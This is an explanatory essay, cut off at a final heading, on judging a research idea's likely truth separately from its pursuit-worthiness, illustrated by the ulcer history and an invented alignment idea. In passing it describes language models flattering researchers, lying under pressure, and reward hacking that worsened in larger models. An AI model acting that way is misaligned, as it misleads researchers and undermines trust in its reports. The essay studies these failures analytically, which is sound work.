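# Judging a research idea's likely truth separately from whether it is worth pursuing

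## Two questions to ask about a research idea

Anyone judging a research idea has to estimate both how likely it is to be right and how good a use of research effort it would be. Philosophers of science call the second the idea's pursuit-worthiness. The two estimates often agree, since most researchers would rather work on ideas that turn out to be true. But they can also differ widely, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about when that happens and whether it is reasonable. The question now matters in practice for AI systems too, because researchers ask them which ideas to work on.

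Suppose a researcher proposes to an AI assistant that training a language model to predict its own answers makes it lie less, and that the effect carries over from small models to the strongest ones. We will call this the self-prediction idea. The example is invented, as are any numbers that go with it. To test the idea, the researcher would give a model a question, have it forecast the answer it is about to give, and train it until its forecasts match its answers. Then the researcher would check whether the model lies less. The researcher works on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, and a reliable way to make models lie less would be a real help in that work. The assistant is itself a language model that can search the literature, criticise a plan, write code and run experiments. The researcher asks it, "What do you think?"

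If the question is whether the idea is right, the assistant has grounds for doubt. The training has to reduce lying, and the effect has to hold in much stronger models. A model could also become very good at predicting its own lies without lying any less.

If the question means "should I work on it?", other facts also matter, such as how much time and compute a test would take and what the researcher would learn if the test failed. A small model might be enough to find out whether the training has any effect. In that case, the researcher could learn something useful from an idea that is probably wrong, using fairly little time and compute.

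### Acceptance and pursuit

For much of the twentieth century, philosophy of science had no obvious place for the question "should I work on this idea?". Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, traces the difficulty to Hans Reichenbach, who in 1938 divided the study of science into the context of discovery, which covers how scientists come to have their ideas, and the context of justification, which covers whether they have good grounds for the theories they choose. Reichenbach and other logical positivists left discovery to historians, sociologists and psychologists, who could describe it, and kept justification for philosophers, who could judge whether scientists had reasoned well.

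Scientists decide whether to work on an idea after someone has had it but before the evidence that would justify believing it is in, so the decision fits badly into either the context of discovery or the context of justification. Scientists give good or bad reasons for the decision, so it isn't merely a matter of biography.

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished two contexts in which scientists choose between theories. In the context of acceptance, they choose which competing theory to treat "as if it were true". In the context of pursuit, they choose which theories to work on, and Laudan observed that these are often "less worthy of belief" than their rivals. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, reads this as a split within Reichenbach's context of justification. Fischer doubts that discovery and justification separate cleanly at all, since judging an idea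 promising both guides the search for new insights and justifies that search.

Acceptance means treating an idea as true, or as the best supported account available. Pursuit means working on an idea by developing, applying or testing it, whether or not one believes it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, borrow a fuller description of pursuit from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which someone formulates a hypothesis more precisely, relates it to other hypotheses, applies it to new areas, draws out its consequences and tests them. Achinstein deliberately did not require the person to believe that the hypothesis is true, or even probable.

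Laudan drew the distinction to solve what philosophers call the problem of innovation. Scientists should set demanding standards for accepting a theory, but a new theory will nearly always have passed fewer tests than an established rival. If scientists worked only on theories that met those standards, nobody would work on the new one, and it would never earn the support it lacks. Paul Feyerabend similarly objected to demanding guarantees that only the research itself could supply. So if science can change its theories rationally, scientists can have good reasons to work on a theory that they do not yet have good reasons to accept.

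As Fischer argues, pursuit and acceptance need distinct criteria, so that a theory nobody should yet accept can score higher for pursuit than one everybody accepts. Merely requiring less evidence for pursuit would let a new theory qualify, but the established theory would still score higher on the same scale, and a scientist with time for only one theory should still choose it. Laudan's proposed criterion for pursuit was the rate at which a line of research solves problems, and later philosophers have proposed many other signs of promise.

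Evidence still matters when deciding whether to pursue an idea. Duerr and Fischer point out that researchers usually want hypotheses that will succeed in the end, so early empirical success is a good reason to keep going. But the probability that an idea is right is only one of the things to consider when deciding whether to work on it.

Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues that many disputes that appear to be about which theory is currently best are really about which is more worth developing. When Copernicus put the sun at the centre, there was no finished sun-centred astronomy to compare with Ptolemy's earth-centred one. On Lichtenstein's account, Copernicus judged that further tinkering was unlikely to make the old system both simpler and more accurate, and that a more basic change might do better. An astronomer could have agreed with him while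 accepting every success of Ptolemy's system.

### The stomach ulcer case

Philosophers' most common example comes from medicine. Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. Around 1980, most specialists attributed them to excess stomach acid, and they had good evidence. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, notes that people who produced more acid were more likely to get ulcers, and that acid-reducing drugs such as cimetidine healed them. The physician Kimball Atwood, writing for Science-Based Medicine, puts the healing rate under acid-reducing treatment above 90%, against about 30% for a placebo. But nobody knew why some people made too much acid, and ulcers tended to return once patients stopped treatment.

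A rival theory held that bacteria caused ulcers. Researchers had seen bacteria in human stomachs as far back as the nineteenth century, but in 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published what seemed to be strong evidence against the theory. He had examined 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy and the rest with gastrointestinal complaints, and found no bacteria in the stomach lining of any of them. Šešelja and Straßer explain in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that this result was misleading because Palmer used a stain that shows tissue structure very well but is poor for finding spiral bacteria, which a silver stain would have shown.

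In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, saw spiral bacteria in a stomach biopsy. Over the next two years he found them in many more samples, usually alongside gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Barry Marshall, a trainee on a six-month gastroenterology placement, joined the work in 1981. Their attempts to grow the bacteria failed repeatedly, partly because the laboratory threw the culture plates away after 48 hours. Colonies finally appeared on a plate that stayed in the incubator for five days over Easter 1982.

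Meanwhile Marshall and Warren had begun a study of 100 patients. That October they found that only people with gastritis had the bacteria, and that all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had them. Marshall submitted a report to the Australian Gastroenterology Society, which accepted 59 of the 67 submissions for its meeting but rejected his.

Fleisher argues that when the two researchers started, the evidence as a whole favoured the acid theory, but that by the standards of good inquiry they were still right to work on the bacterial one. They had an unexplained observation that they could repeat, a stain that made the bacteria visible, and a supply of biopsies to examine. These were good reasons to investigate whether bacteria cause ulcers, even though they were only weak evidence that bacteria do.

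David Forman, of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in Britain, is a clearer example of pursuit without acceptance than Marshall, who had become convinced by 1983. Thagard reports that Forman considered Marshall's claims about bacteria and stomach disease, including cancer, "totally crazy" and thought them worth disproving. Forman was pursuing the idea in Achinstein's sense, even though he expected it to fail. He later concluded that the infection was a major factor in both stomach cancer and ulcers.

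Good grounds for accepting the idea came later. Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, but it cleared up without becoming an ulcer, so the experiment left open whether the bacteria cause ulcers. A trial by Marshall, Warren and colleagues provided stronger evidence. They gave 100 infected ulcer patients either cimetidine or bismuth, together with either an antibiotic or a placebo. Within twelve months, ulcers had returned in 84% of the patients who still carried the bacteria and in 21% of those who did not. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcers. When the Nobel Assembly (2005) awarded Marshall and Warren the prize in medicine, it attributed more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ulcers to the bacterium, by then named *Helicobacter pylori*.

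### Doubts about the popular version

The popular version of the story blames Palmer's study for persuading a whole profession to drop a correct theory that was still under consideration, and so setting medicine back about thirty years. Philosophers have built on that version, including Kevin Zollman, who used it to illustrate a model of how scientists share results.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked the popular claim that Palmer ended research into bacteria as a cause of ulcers. They collected English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer published, and searched the text for words related to bacteria. Of the 162 papers they analysed, four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed it in any detail. Words containing "acid" appeared in 145. It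 is hard to see how Palmer could have ended research that hardly anyone was doing. The search covered only one language and one database, but it is better evidence than the popular version had.

Radomski and colleagues offer other reasons for the decline. Early researchers had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their findings. Surgery to cut the nerve that controls acid secretion seemed to work. Many doctors had become interested in stress and personality, especially after ulcers spread among troops in the Second World War.

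Šešelja and Straßer argue that doctors were wrong to leave the bacterial theory alone. In their view, it was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, even after Palmer's study, because it had open lines of research and its defenders could answer the main objections. For example, Freedberg and Barron had warned in 1940 that the kind of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable, and Palmer cited their paper. So a doctor in 1955 could have read Palmer, concluded that bacteria probably did not cause ulcers, and still had a good reason to repeat the study with a silver stain.

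Atwood is less inclined to blame anybody. In Atwood's account, researchers first needed both methods for growing bacteria that are very hard to culture and a safe way to take stomach samples from living patients, which flexible endoscopes made widely available only in the late 1970s. That somewhat weakens the charge that dogma held medicine back. It also suggests that a new instrument can make an idea much more worth pursuing without changing the evidence for it.

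Atwood also tells the story of John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner who began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958 and could not get the treatment approved. In 1967 Lykoudis proposed a trial to the health minister, with 50 patients on the usual treatment and 50 on the new one. He wrote that refusing to approve the drug was understandable but refusing to test it was not, which more or less stated Laudan's distinction ten years before Laudan did. The officials had a fair case against accepting the treatment, because Lykoudis had never identified the bacteria and his evidence consisted largely of patients' reports, but these were much weaker reasons to refuse a trial of 100 people.

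The ulcer case can mislead because everyone knows how it ended, and philosophers retell it because the unlikely theory won. Atwood describes a case that went the other way. Early in the twentieth century, some psychiatrists became convinced that bacteria in the mouth caused insanity, and they had patients' teeth, tonsils and even colons removed. The ulcer case can show that it is sometimes reasonable to work on an idea that the evidence is against, but not how often such ideas succeed. The distinction between pursuit and acceptance also rules out the psychiatrists' error, which was to treat patients as though the theory were already established.

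### Well supported and not worth the work

Some poorly supported ideas deserve work, and Ernan McMullin argued in 1976 that, conversely, some of the best established theories have very little research left in them. He compared a theory's epistemic status, meaning how well established it is, with its heuristic potential, meaning how much new research it could lead to. High potential is not evidence that a theory is well established, and may even be evidence against it, because a theory with much left to explore contains much that nobody has tested.

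Fischer illustrates this with two examples from the philosopher Thomas Nickles. David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants, a branch of algebra, solved a long-standing problem and thereby ended a research programme. James Watson and Francis Crick also solved a long-standing problem when they worked out the structure of DNA, but their answer suggested how genetic material copies itself, and a new field grew out of it. Both results deserved acceptance, but a young scientist choosing what to work on would have been much better off with DNA.

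The self-prediction idea could end up in Hilbert's position. If several groups had already shown, in models of every size, that the training reduces lying, the idea would be about as well established as ideas in the field get, and one more experiment to confirm it would be a poor use of the researcher's year.

### What goes wrong with a single verdict

If the assistant gives a single overall verdict that the idea probably won't work, that may be accurate as an estimate of truth. But the researcher asked partly to decide what to do next, and will very likely take the verdict as advice to drop the idea. An adviser in Perth in 1981 who told Marshall only the balance of the evidence about ulcers would have said nothing false, but would still have talked him out of the project.

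Suppose instead that the assistant calls the idea promising. It may mean only that a small test would take little work and be informative. The researcher may hear that the idea is likely to be right, and may build other work on it or tell colleagues that it reduces lying. In both cases one estimate has replaced the other, which is the error of conflation. The researcher can't detect the error from the answer alone, because "promising" and "probably won't work" could each be an answer to either question.

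Language models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, which makes this worse. A researcher who presents an idea with obvious enthusiasm usually hopes to hear that it is good, and a single verdict makes it easy for the assistant to say so. There is almost always some reason to work on an idea, so the assistant can truthfully call it interesting or testable and give the impression that it is also right, without saying anything false.

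An assistant trained hard against flattery could fail in the opposite way. It might distrust any encouragement, report only its doubts about whether the idea is true, and so press its scepticism on a researcher who had a good experiment in mind. Both failures are easier to avoid if the assistant gives a truth verdict on how likely the idea is to be right, and a separate pursuit verdict on whether it is worth working on, by whom and how far. For the self-prediction idea, the assistant might say that the claim about the strongest models is probably false, but that a small experiment on the training itself is still worth running. The researcher can then dispute either verdict while accepting the other.

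## Settling which claim and which work are being judged

A researcher and an assistant can both judge whether an idea is likely true separately from whether it is worth pursuing and still misunderstand each other, because "the idea" may refer to several different claims and "working on it" to several different projects. The same misunderstanding occurs between researchers.

In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what goes on inside language models, reported poor results with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature matches a concept people can recognise. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used these features to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways that did not appear in the training data. A linear probe, a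 much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's activity, was nearly perfect. The detectors built from features did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests, and partly for that reason the team set aside fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for the time being.

Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment had not tested what the team thought it had. Marks argued that even a sparse autoencoder that split all of a model's activity into understandable parts might not make a better detector. In the exchange that followed, a member of the DeepMind team no longer described the tool as a way to find the "true representational directions" a model uses, but as something like a clustering method, useful for suggesting hypotheses. Marks had always thought of it that way, but granted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's workings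 should now change their minds.

After that, they still disagreed, mainly about what interpretability is for, which is a much narrower disagreement than whether sparse autoencoders work. Marks attributed perhaps 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody had anticipated, and suspected that the DeepMind researchers attributed nearly all of it to that.

### Four ways for the idea to be wrong

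"The self-prediction idea is probably wrong" could mean that its premise is false, that the training has no effect on lying, that the effect doesn't carry over to stronger models, or that the effect is real but too small to matter. Someone can hold any one of these views without the others, and each needs different evidence.

A natural argument for the idea starts from the premise that models already know something about how they will behave, and that training can bring this knowledge to bear on what they say. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models have such knowledge by asking them how often they would, for example, drop a correct answer when a user pushed back, and comparing the forecasts with what the models did. Across nine evaluations, the average correlation between forecast and behavior was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.24 when the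 models saw the exact test questions. But asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28, so the models seemed to know something about AI assistants in general but very little about themselves.

That is fairly strong evidence against the premise, at least for models without special training, but much weaker evidence against the method, because training might create self-knowledge or reduce lying by some other route. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the training improved some narrow self-predictions but also changed the behaviour the models were predicting. That change is a nuisance for anyone who wants accurate forecasts, but the researcher with the self-prediction idea wants the behaviour to change, and needs to know whether it changes towards less lying.

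The existing work closest to the method itself is *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). The paper gives a 27-billion-parameter model a second role, the observer, and trains the observer to answer questions about what the model would do or has just done. It then uses the observer to detect sycophancy, lying and other misbehaviour. The observer averaged 0.907 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.864 for a version of the model trained to be honest and then questioned.

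The study measured how well the observer detected lies, whereas the self-prediction idea is that the model will tell fewer of them. An assistant searching the literature could easily miss this difference and cite the study as support. The experimenters added training designed to keep the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, so they were trying to prevent the kind of change the researcher hopes for. The observer was also slightly worse than the best alternative method at detecting lies told under pressure.

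The study also seems to contradict Blandfort and Pawar about self-knowledge. Two larger models, trained on the same data about the 27-billion-parameter model, scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer benefited from being part of the model it described. Both findings could be right, because Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked models without training in self-prediction to forecast rates of behaviour, whereas the observer had such training and judged finished conversations. The claim that "models know themselves" is too vague for either study to settle.

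Whether an effect carries over to stronger models depends on what "stronger" means. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception. The gains held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But the original models had only about two to seven billion parameters, so the larger ones were still far from the strongest models in use.

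Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tried a bigger jump, from a model of four billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. They wanted to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. On the four-billion-parameter model, one of their best methods closed 78% of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong one could reach with correct labels. On Sonnet 4, the same method gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the larger model's preferences badly, and they don't take the result to show a fundamental limit. So a method's failure to carry over can mean either that the effect is absent in stronger models or that nobody has yet adapted the method to them.

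An effect can also be real and still make no practical difference. Chen and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A method that raises an honesty score from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to 100%. Whether that is enough depends on the use. It might be a good result for a first experiment but not nearly enough for someone who needs to rely on a model's answers.

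The comparison matters as much as the size. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes several promising results for sparse autoencoders that shrank or vanished when Subhash and Josh tried harder to find a good rival method. In one test, detectors using sparse autoencoders beat the rival methods on 19.6% of datasets, which fell to 8.7% once the rivals could also use information from the whole text. The self-prediction training could similarly look good compared with a model that had no extra training, but add nothing to ordinary honesty training.

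### What it means for a method to be true

Only a claim about what a training method does can be true or false, not the method itself. The claim has to name the method, the models, the measure of lying, the comparison and the size of the effect. "Self-prediction training makes models lie less" leaves out most of these, so two people can read the same result and disagree about whether it confirms the idea.

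The measure needs care because a false answer isn't always a lie. Chen and colleagues count a model as deceptive when, under pressure, it states something it knows to be false, so the researcher needs a separate way to find out what the model knows. If the researcher only counted wrong answers, a model that had learned more facts would seem more honest.

A research programme is harder to define, since it is a series of attempts that share a guiding idea. Suppose the researcher mainly wants to use self-knowledge to make models honest, and the self-prediction training is just the first attempt. Its failure would count against the programme without refuting it. The philosopher Nyrup, in a thesis on how scientists choose what to pursue, points out that people can reasonably work on a theory they know to be false, either to develop it into one that could be true or to find out whether it contains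 some truth that other theories miss. They still need a plausible claim, but it can be that the theory "can be developed into a plausible theory". When judging a programme's likely truth, a reviewer should therefore estimate the chance that some version will work, and state which versions the estimate covers.

Subhash and Josh make the same distinction in their own field. They found little evidence that sparse autoencoders are useful in their current form. They still think it reasonable to work on a more ambitious version if someone has a promising direction, as long as nobody confuses doing so with believing that the current form is great.

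### Who would pursue what, and for which goals

Questions about pursuit need the same treatment. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer propose a general pattern in which it is rational for a person or group Y to pursue X if and only if pursuing X serves a set of goals Z. X is whatever Y would work on. "Is this worth pursuing?" specifies none of the three, and people fill them in differently without noticing.

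X can be a theory, a phenomenon or a technology, and these call for different standards. Šešelja and colleagues give the example that it was worth checking the correlation between smoking and lung cancer even before anyone had a good theory to explain it. The self-prediction idea could be a phenomenon to check (does lying fall after this training?), a theory to develop (why would it fall?) or a tool to build for companies that train models. Someone who thinks the theory is hopeless might still want the phenomenon checked. Unlike a theory, a tool also has to be safe and easy to use.

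"Pursue" also covers a wide range of work. Duerr and Fischer's *The only game in town* uses a definition from Achinstein (1990) that includes everything from stating a hypothesis precisely to testing its consequences, and doesn't require believing the hypothesis.

Nyrup, following Achinstein, gives the example of Niels Bohr, who in 1913 proposed that electrons move only in certain stable orbits. Bohr argued for the model because he wanted other physicists to test and develop it. He didn't claim that it was correct or even probable, and told a colleague that he would have to wait for experimental results.

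On this definition, the researcher could pursue the self-prediction idea for an afternoon by writing it down properly and working out what follows from it. For example, if the model becomes more honest because it learns about itself, then training it to predict another model's answers should help less. Working out that comparison requires no compute and would make a later experiment more informative. The researcher could also pursue the idea for a year, with training runs on a series of larger models, so an assistant that says only "worth pursuing" hasn't said which it recommends.

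Y matters because people differ in skills, equipment and alternatives. Individual pursuit-worthiness is how well the work would use a particular person's effort. Communal pursuit-worthiness is whether a research community would benefit from somebody doing it. Šešelja and colleagues note that a scientist who concludes "I should pursue theory T1" doesn't disagree with a colleague who concludes "I should pursue theory T2". They may both think the field needs work on each theory.

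They also separate a research directive, which tells Y what to work on, from an evaluative stance, which judges what would be good for the field. Fischer gives the example of a philosopher who considers climate research highly worth pursuing but has no reason to take it up. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave themselves a directive to work on other things, but wrote that they did not think sparse autoencoders were useless or that nobody should work on them. A young researcher who read the decision as a verdict on the whole field would have read more into it than the team claimed. The team moved further in the same direction, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes its turn from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards work that it can check on today's models.

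Y can also be an AI agent. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one of their AI research agents at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Wen and colleagues put theirs at about $22 an hour, including the computing power for experiments. At those prices, a routine test of the self-prediction idea might be worth giving to an agent for a weekend even if it isn't worth a month of the researcher's time, provided that the researcher has time to check the results.

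The goals, Z, have to be ones that Y has, or the advice gives Y no reason to act. Šešelja and colleagues distinguish epistemic goals, such as explaining something, from practical ones, such as preventing harm or advancing a career. The same experiment could suit a doctoral student who needs a result that is publishable whichever way it comes out, but be useless to a company's safety team that cares only about methods it can use on its next model.

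Nyrup adds that one can judge a choice either by the goals of the person making it or by the goals the judge thinks that person should have. An assistant may do either, but if it silently substitutes its own view of what alignment research needs, it will answer a question the researcher didn't ask. If it would weigh the goals differently, it can say so openly.

### Worth doing and worth doing first

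An idea has absolute pursuit-worthiness if the likely gains justify the effort at all, and comparative pursuit-worthiness if it is a better use of effort than some alternative. (Nyrup instead calls the best available choice "absolutely pursuit worthy" and the weaker standard "minimal".) Ideas often meet the first standard but not the second, because most researchers have more worthwhile ideas than time. Smith and colleagues were making a comparative judgement when they speculated that their field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders. That judgement is consistent with their view that some further work on them would be valuable.

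Two projects are easy to compare when they cost the same or promise the same gain. Usually they differ in both, and ranking each on its own can mislead. Šešelja and colleagues imagine someone choosing among several theories, two of which look best when judged individually. Because one of those two would use up the whole budget, it may be better to fund the cheaper one together with a third, slightly less promising theory. Similarly, a small test of the self-prediction idea might rank below the researcher's main project and still be worth running alongside it.

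For the self-prediction idea, the assistant now has two questions to answer:

1. How likely is it that training a model to predict its own answers makes it lie less than comparable training without self-prediction, by enough to matter, in small models and also in the strongest ones?
2. Given this researcher's goals, resources and other options, is testing the training on a small model a good use of their effort, and how far beyond that should they go?

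The researcher may already have supplied some of the details, and the assistant can state a reasonable assumption where a gap is minor. Otherwise, it should ask:

- What would count as a lie, and how would you measure it?
- Which models do you mean by "the strongest", and would you repeat the training on them?
- How large a drop in lying would matter to you, and compared with what?
- Why do you expect the training to work, and would you still want to try it if that reason turned out to be wrong?
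- Are you deciding on a quick test, a long project, or what the field should do?
- What do you hope to get out of the work, what time and compute do you have, and what would you do instead?

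## Estimating how likely the idea is to be right

The self-prediction idea makes two claims: the training reduces lying in small models, and the effect carries over to the strongest ones. Both must hold for the idea to be right, so the assistant can estimate them one at a time and multiply:

P(idea is right) = P(effect is real in small models) × P(effect carries over, given that it is real in small models)

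Suppose the assistant puts the chance of a real effect in small models at 0.25, and the chance that a real effect then carries over at 0.40. The chance that the whole idea is right is then 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. Both the idea and the numbers are invented. As before, an effect counts as "real" only if training with self-prediction beats comparable training without it by enough to matter.

Splitting the claim helps because different evidence bears on each part. It also lets a researcher who finds 0.10 too low say whether the assistant has underrated the method or been too pessimistic about scale.

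### Starting from similar cases

A reference class is a set of similar past cases with known outcomes. The share that succeeded gives a first estimate, which the assistant then adjusts for anything unusual about the current case.

One possible base rate for the effect in small models comes from the study in which Chen and colleagues had AI agents devise training methods against alignment failures. For comparison, they collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, and tried each idea on a small model. On three of the seven failures, no idea scored above zero. That result would fit a success rate of a little under one in five, assuming about four ideas per failure and the same independent chance of success for each idea. The scoring was strict: a method got zero unless it improved every one of several benchmarks without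 clearly damaging the model's general abilities.

The assistant could raise this figure because the researcher, unlike the people in that study, can revise the method after a first failure. But Blandfort and Pawar found that models without special training know very little about themselves, which counts against the idea's premise and is a reason to lower the figure. Either 0.15 or 0.25 would be a reasonable estimate.

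Other reference classes give much higher figures. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers, each with a success threshold fixed in advance, and about 37% passed. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked models for changes that would improve small machine-learning systems. Between 52% and 88% of the changes improved the system, depending on which model proposed them, but any improvement counted, however small. The self-prediction idea has to beat comparable training by enough to matter, so the assistant should start nearer the lower figures.

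The evidence on whether results carry over to larger models or other tasks is more mixed. Chen and colleagues' best methods kept their gains on larger models, but those methods had already won a competition on the smaller ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that training models to be consistent with themselves suppressed reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how success is measured) in 58% of runs on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. At 70 billion, it did so in no runs, and reward hacking rose by 23 points on average, though two other problems improved. Results can also change with the task. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes a method that closed 94% of the gap it targeted in mathematics but only 47% in code.

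In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) collects published trends across model sizes and finds that their direction depends on the risk and often on the method. Even the trends for honesty conflict. In one study, the largest models were the least truthful, but in another, larger models answered more accurately when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. Most of these comparisons cover only two to five model sizes.

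Canale also gives a mathematical reason for caution. If the effort needed to keep a failure below a fixed level is a sum of power laws in model size, the fastest-growing term matters little at first but eventually dominates, so a curve fitted to small models will underestimate the effort that large ones need. Nobody knows whether lying follows this pattern, but the possibility, together with the mixed record, makes 0.40 easier to defend than 0.80.

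### Giving a range and saying what would change it

Reporting only 0.10 makes the estimate look more exact than it is. Suppose the assistant could defend 0.15 to 0.40 for the effect in small models and 0.25 to 0.60 for carrying over (these numbers are invented too). Multiplying the low ends together, and then the high ends, gives a range of about 0.04 to 0.24. This range is deliberately wide, because both estimates would have to be off in the same direction to reach either end. The assistant can then say "about 10%, and I'd find it hard to argue for less than 4% or more than 25%".

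The estimate should also come with a description of the results that would change it. If a good experiment established the effect in small models, the first factor would rise to nearly 1 and the probability that the idea is right would be about 0.40. If the experiment clearly showed there was no effect, the probability that the idea is right as stated would be close to zero.

Most results are less decisive, and odds make them easier to work with. A probability of 0.25 is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose a pilot study gives a result that is three times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by this ratio, called the Bayes factor, gives 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.50. The probability of the whole idea then rises to 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. Results from several sizes of model would mainly affect the 0.40 instead.

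### Steps that depend on each other

The 0.40 is the chance that the effect carries over to the strongest models if it is real in small models. An assistant that forgets this condition might estimate the overall chance that the training works in the strongest models as 0.10. Multiplying that by 0.25 would give 0.025 and count its doubts about the small models twice.

The same evidence can also change both factors. If the pilot found a large effect in four unrelated model families, the effect would be more likely to be real and to carry over. A small effect in one model would raise the 0.40 much less.

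Splitting the claim into more steps can make the estimate less accurate. Ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each give a combined probability of about 0.11, so almost any idea looks very unlikely to be right if someone splits it into enough steps and doesn't raise the later probabilities to reflect the success of the earlier steps. A step is worth separating when it has its own evidence.

The multiplication also leaves out the possibility that self-prediction training works only in strong models, perhaps because small ones have too little self-knowledge to draw on. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a similar pattern in emergent misalignment, in which training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave much more widely. Across 13 models, the effect was near zero in the smallest and largest in those above 200 billion parameters. If self-prediction training had a 0.04 chance of working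 in strong models when small models show no effect, this would add 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03. The idea as stated would still be wrong, since it says that the effect starts in small models. But for a researcher who cares only about the strongest models, a failed test on small models wouldn't quite rule out an effect.

### Young fields and borrowed opinions

Alignment research is young, and nobody has a long list of past attempts to make models honest through self-knowledge. Published papers are a poor substitute because researchers publish their failures less often than their successes. So the assistant usually has to use a reference class from a neighbouring field.

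Results from earlier experiments often help in estimating whether a new idea is right. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked a model to predict which changes to a training or inference set-up would help most. Records of earlier experiments in the same set-up raised the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate comparison, records from other set-ups raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. Increasing the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum, tested in one set-up, raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. An assistant with an hour to judge whether an idea is right would probably do better to look for past results than to think harder.

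But borrowed cases can also mislead. One of Wang and colleagues' tests concerned a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Based on similar changes elsewhere, most of which had helped, a simple statistical method predicted a gain of 0.018 on a measure of how well the model predicts text. The actual result was a loss of 0.036. The set-up already used Muon, so the earlier gains were not available a second time. The language model, without any records, predicted a loss of 0.035. Before borrowing a success rate, the assistant should ask what produced the successes and whether it can still help in the new case.

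An assistant that finds no good reference class may fall back on what people in the field think. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts which of two published ideas had worked better. On 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, the majority of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, about as good as tossing a coin. Individual experts agreed with their majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people guessing at random. So the experts had only a mild shared opinion, and it didn't help them choose correctly. With so few pairs, the true accuracy could easily be ten points higher.

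Expert opinion is still evidence, particularly when the experts have tried something similar, but the assistant should avoid counting the same evidence several times. If three review articles and a forum thread all cite the same experiment as grounds for doubting that models have useful self-knowledge, the assistant has one experiment to weigh. It should be able to name the observations behind its estimate. If it can't, it should tell the researcher that the estimate mostly reflects current opinion. Ratings of an idea's novelty, or of how many people will adopt it, are even less useful here because they don't measure whether the idea is right.

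### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if claims given a 10% chance turn out true about 10% of the time. Discrimination is the separate skill of giving higher probabilities to claims that turn out true than to claims that don't. Someone who gives every idea the field's average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone choose between ideas.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured both. They showed models up to 16 experimental results related to a biological hypothesis and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true, as half of them were. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol discriminated fairly well, and would rank a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four. To judge the probabilities themselves, Igoe and colleagues used the Brier score:

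Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Neither model did significantly better than that, and their probabilities were generally too low. Telling models to start from 50% improved calibration slightly but made the ranking worse. Models also tended to change their estimates in response to new evidence by more than the outcomes justified.

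Rescaling the models' probabilities against known outcomes corrected much of their miscalibration. An assistant's estimates for alignment ideas can be corrected the same way only if somebody records them and how the ideas turned out. Without such a record, a researcher should trust an assistant's ranking of several ideas more than its exact percentages.

### Predicting experiments before anyone runs them

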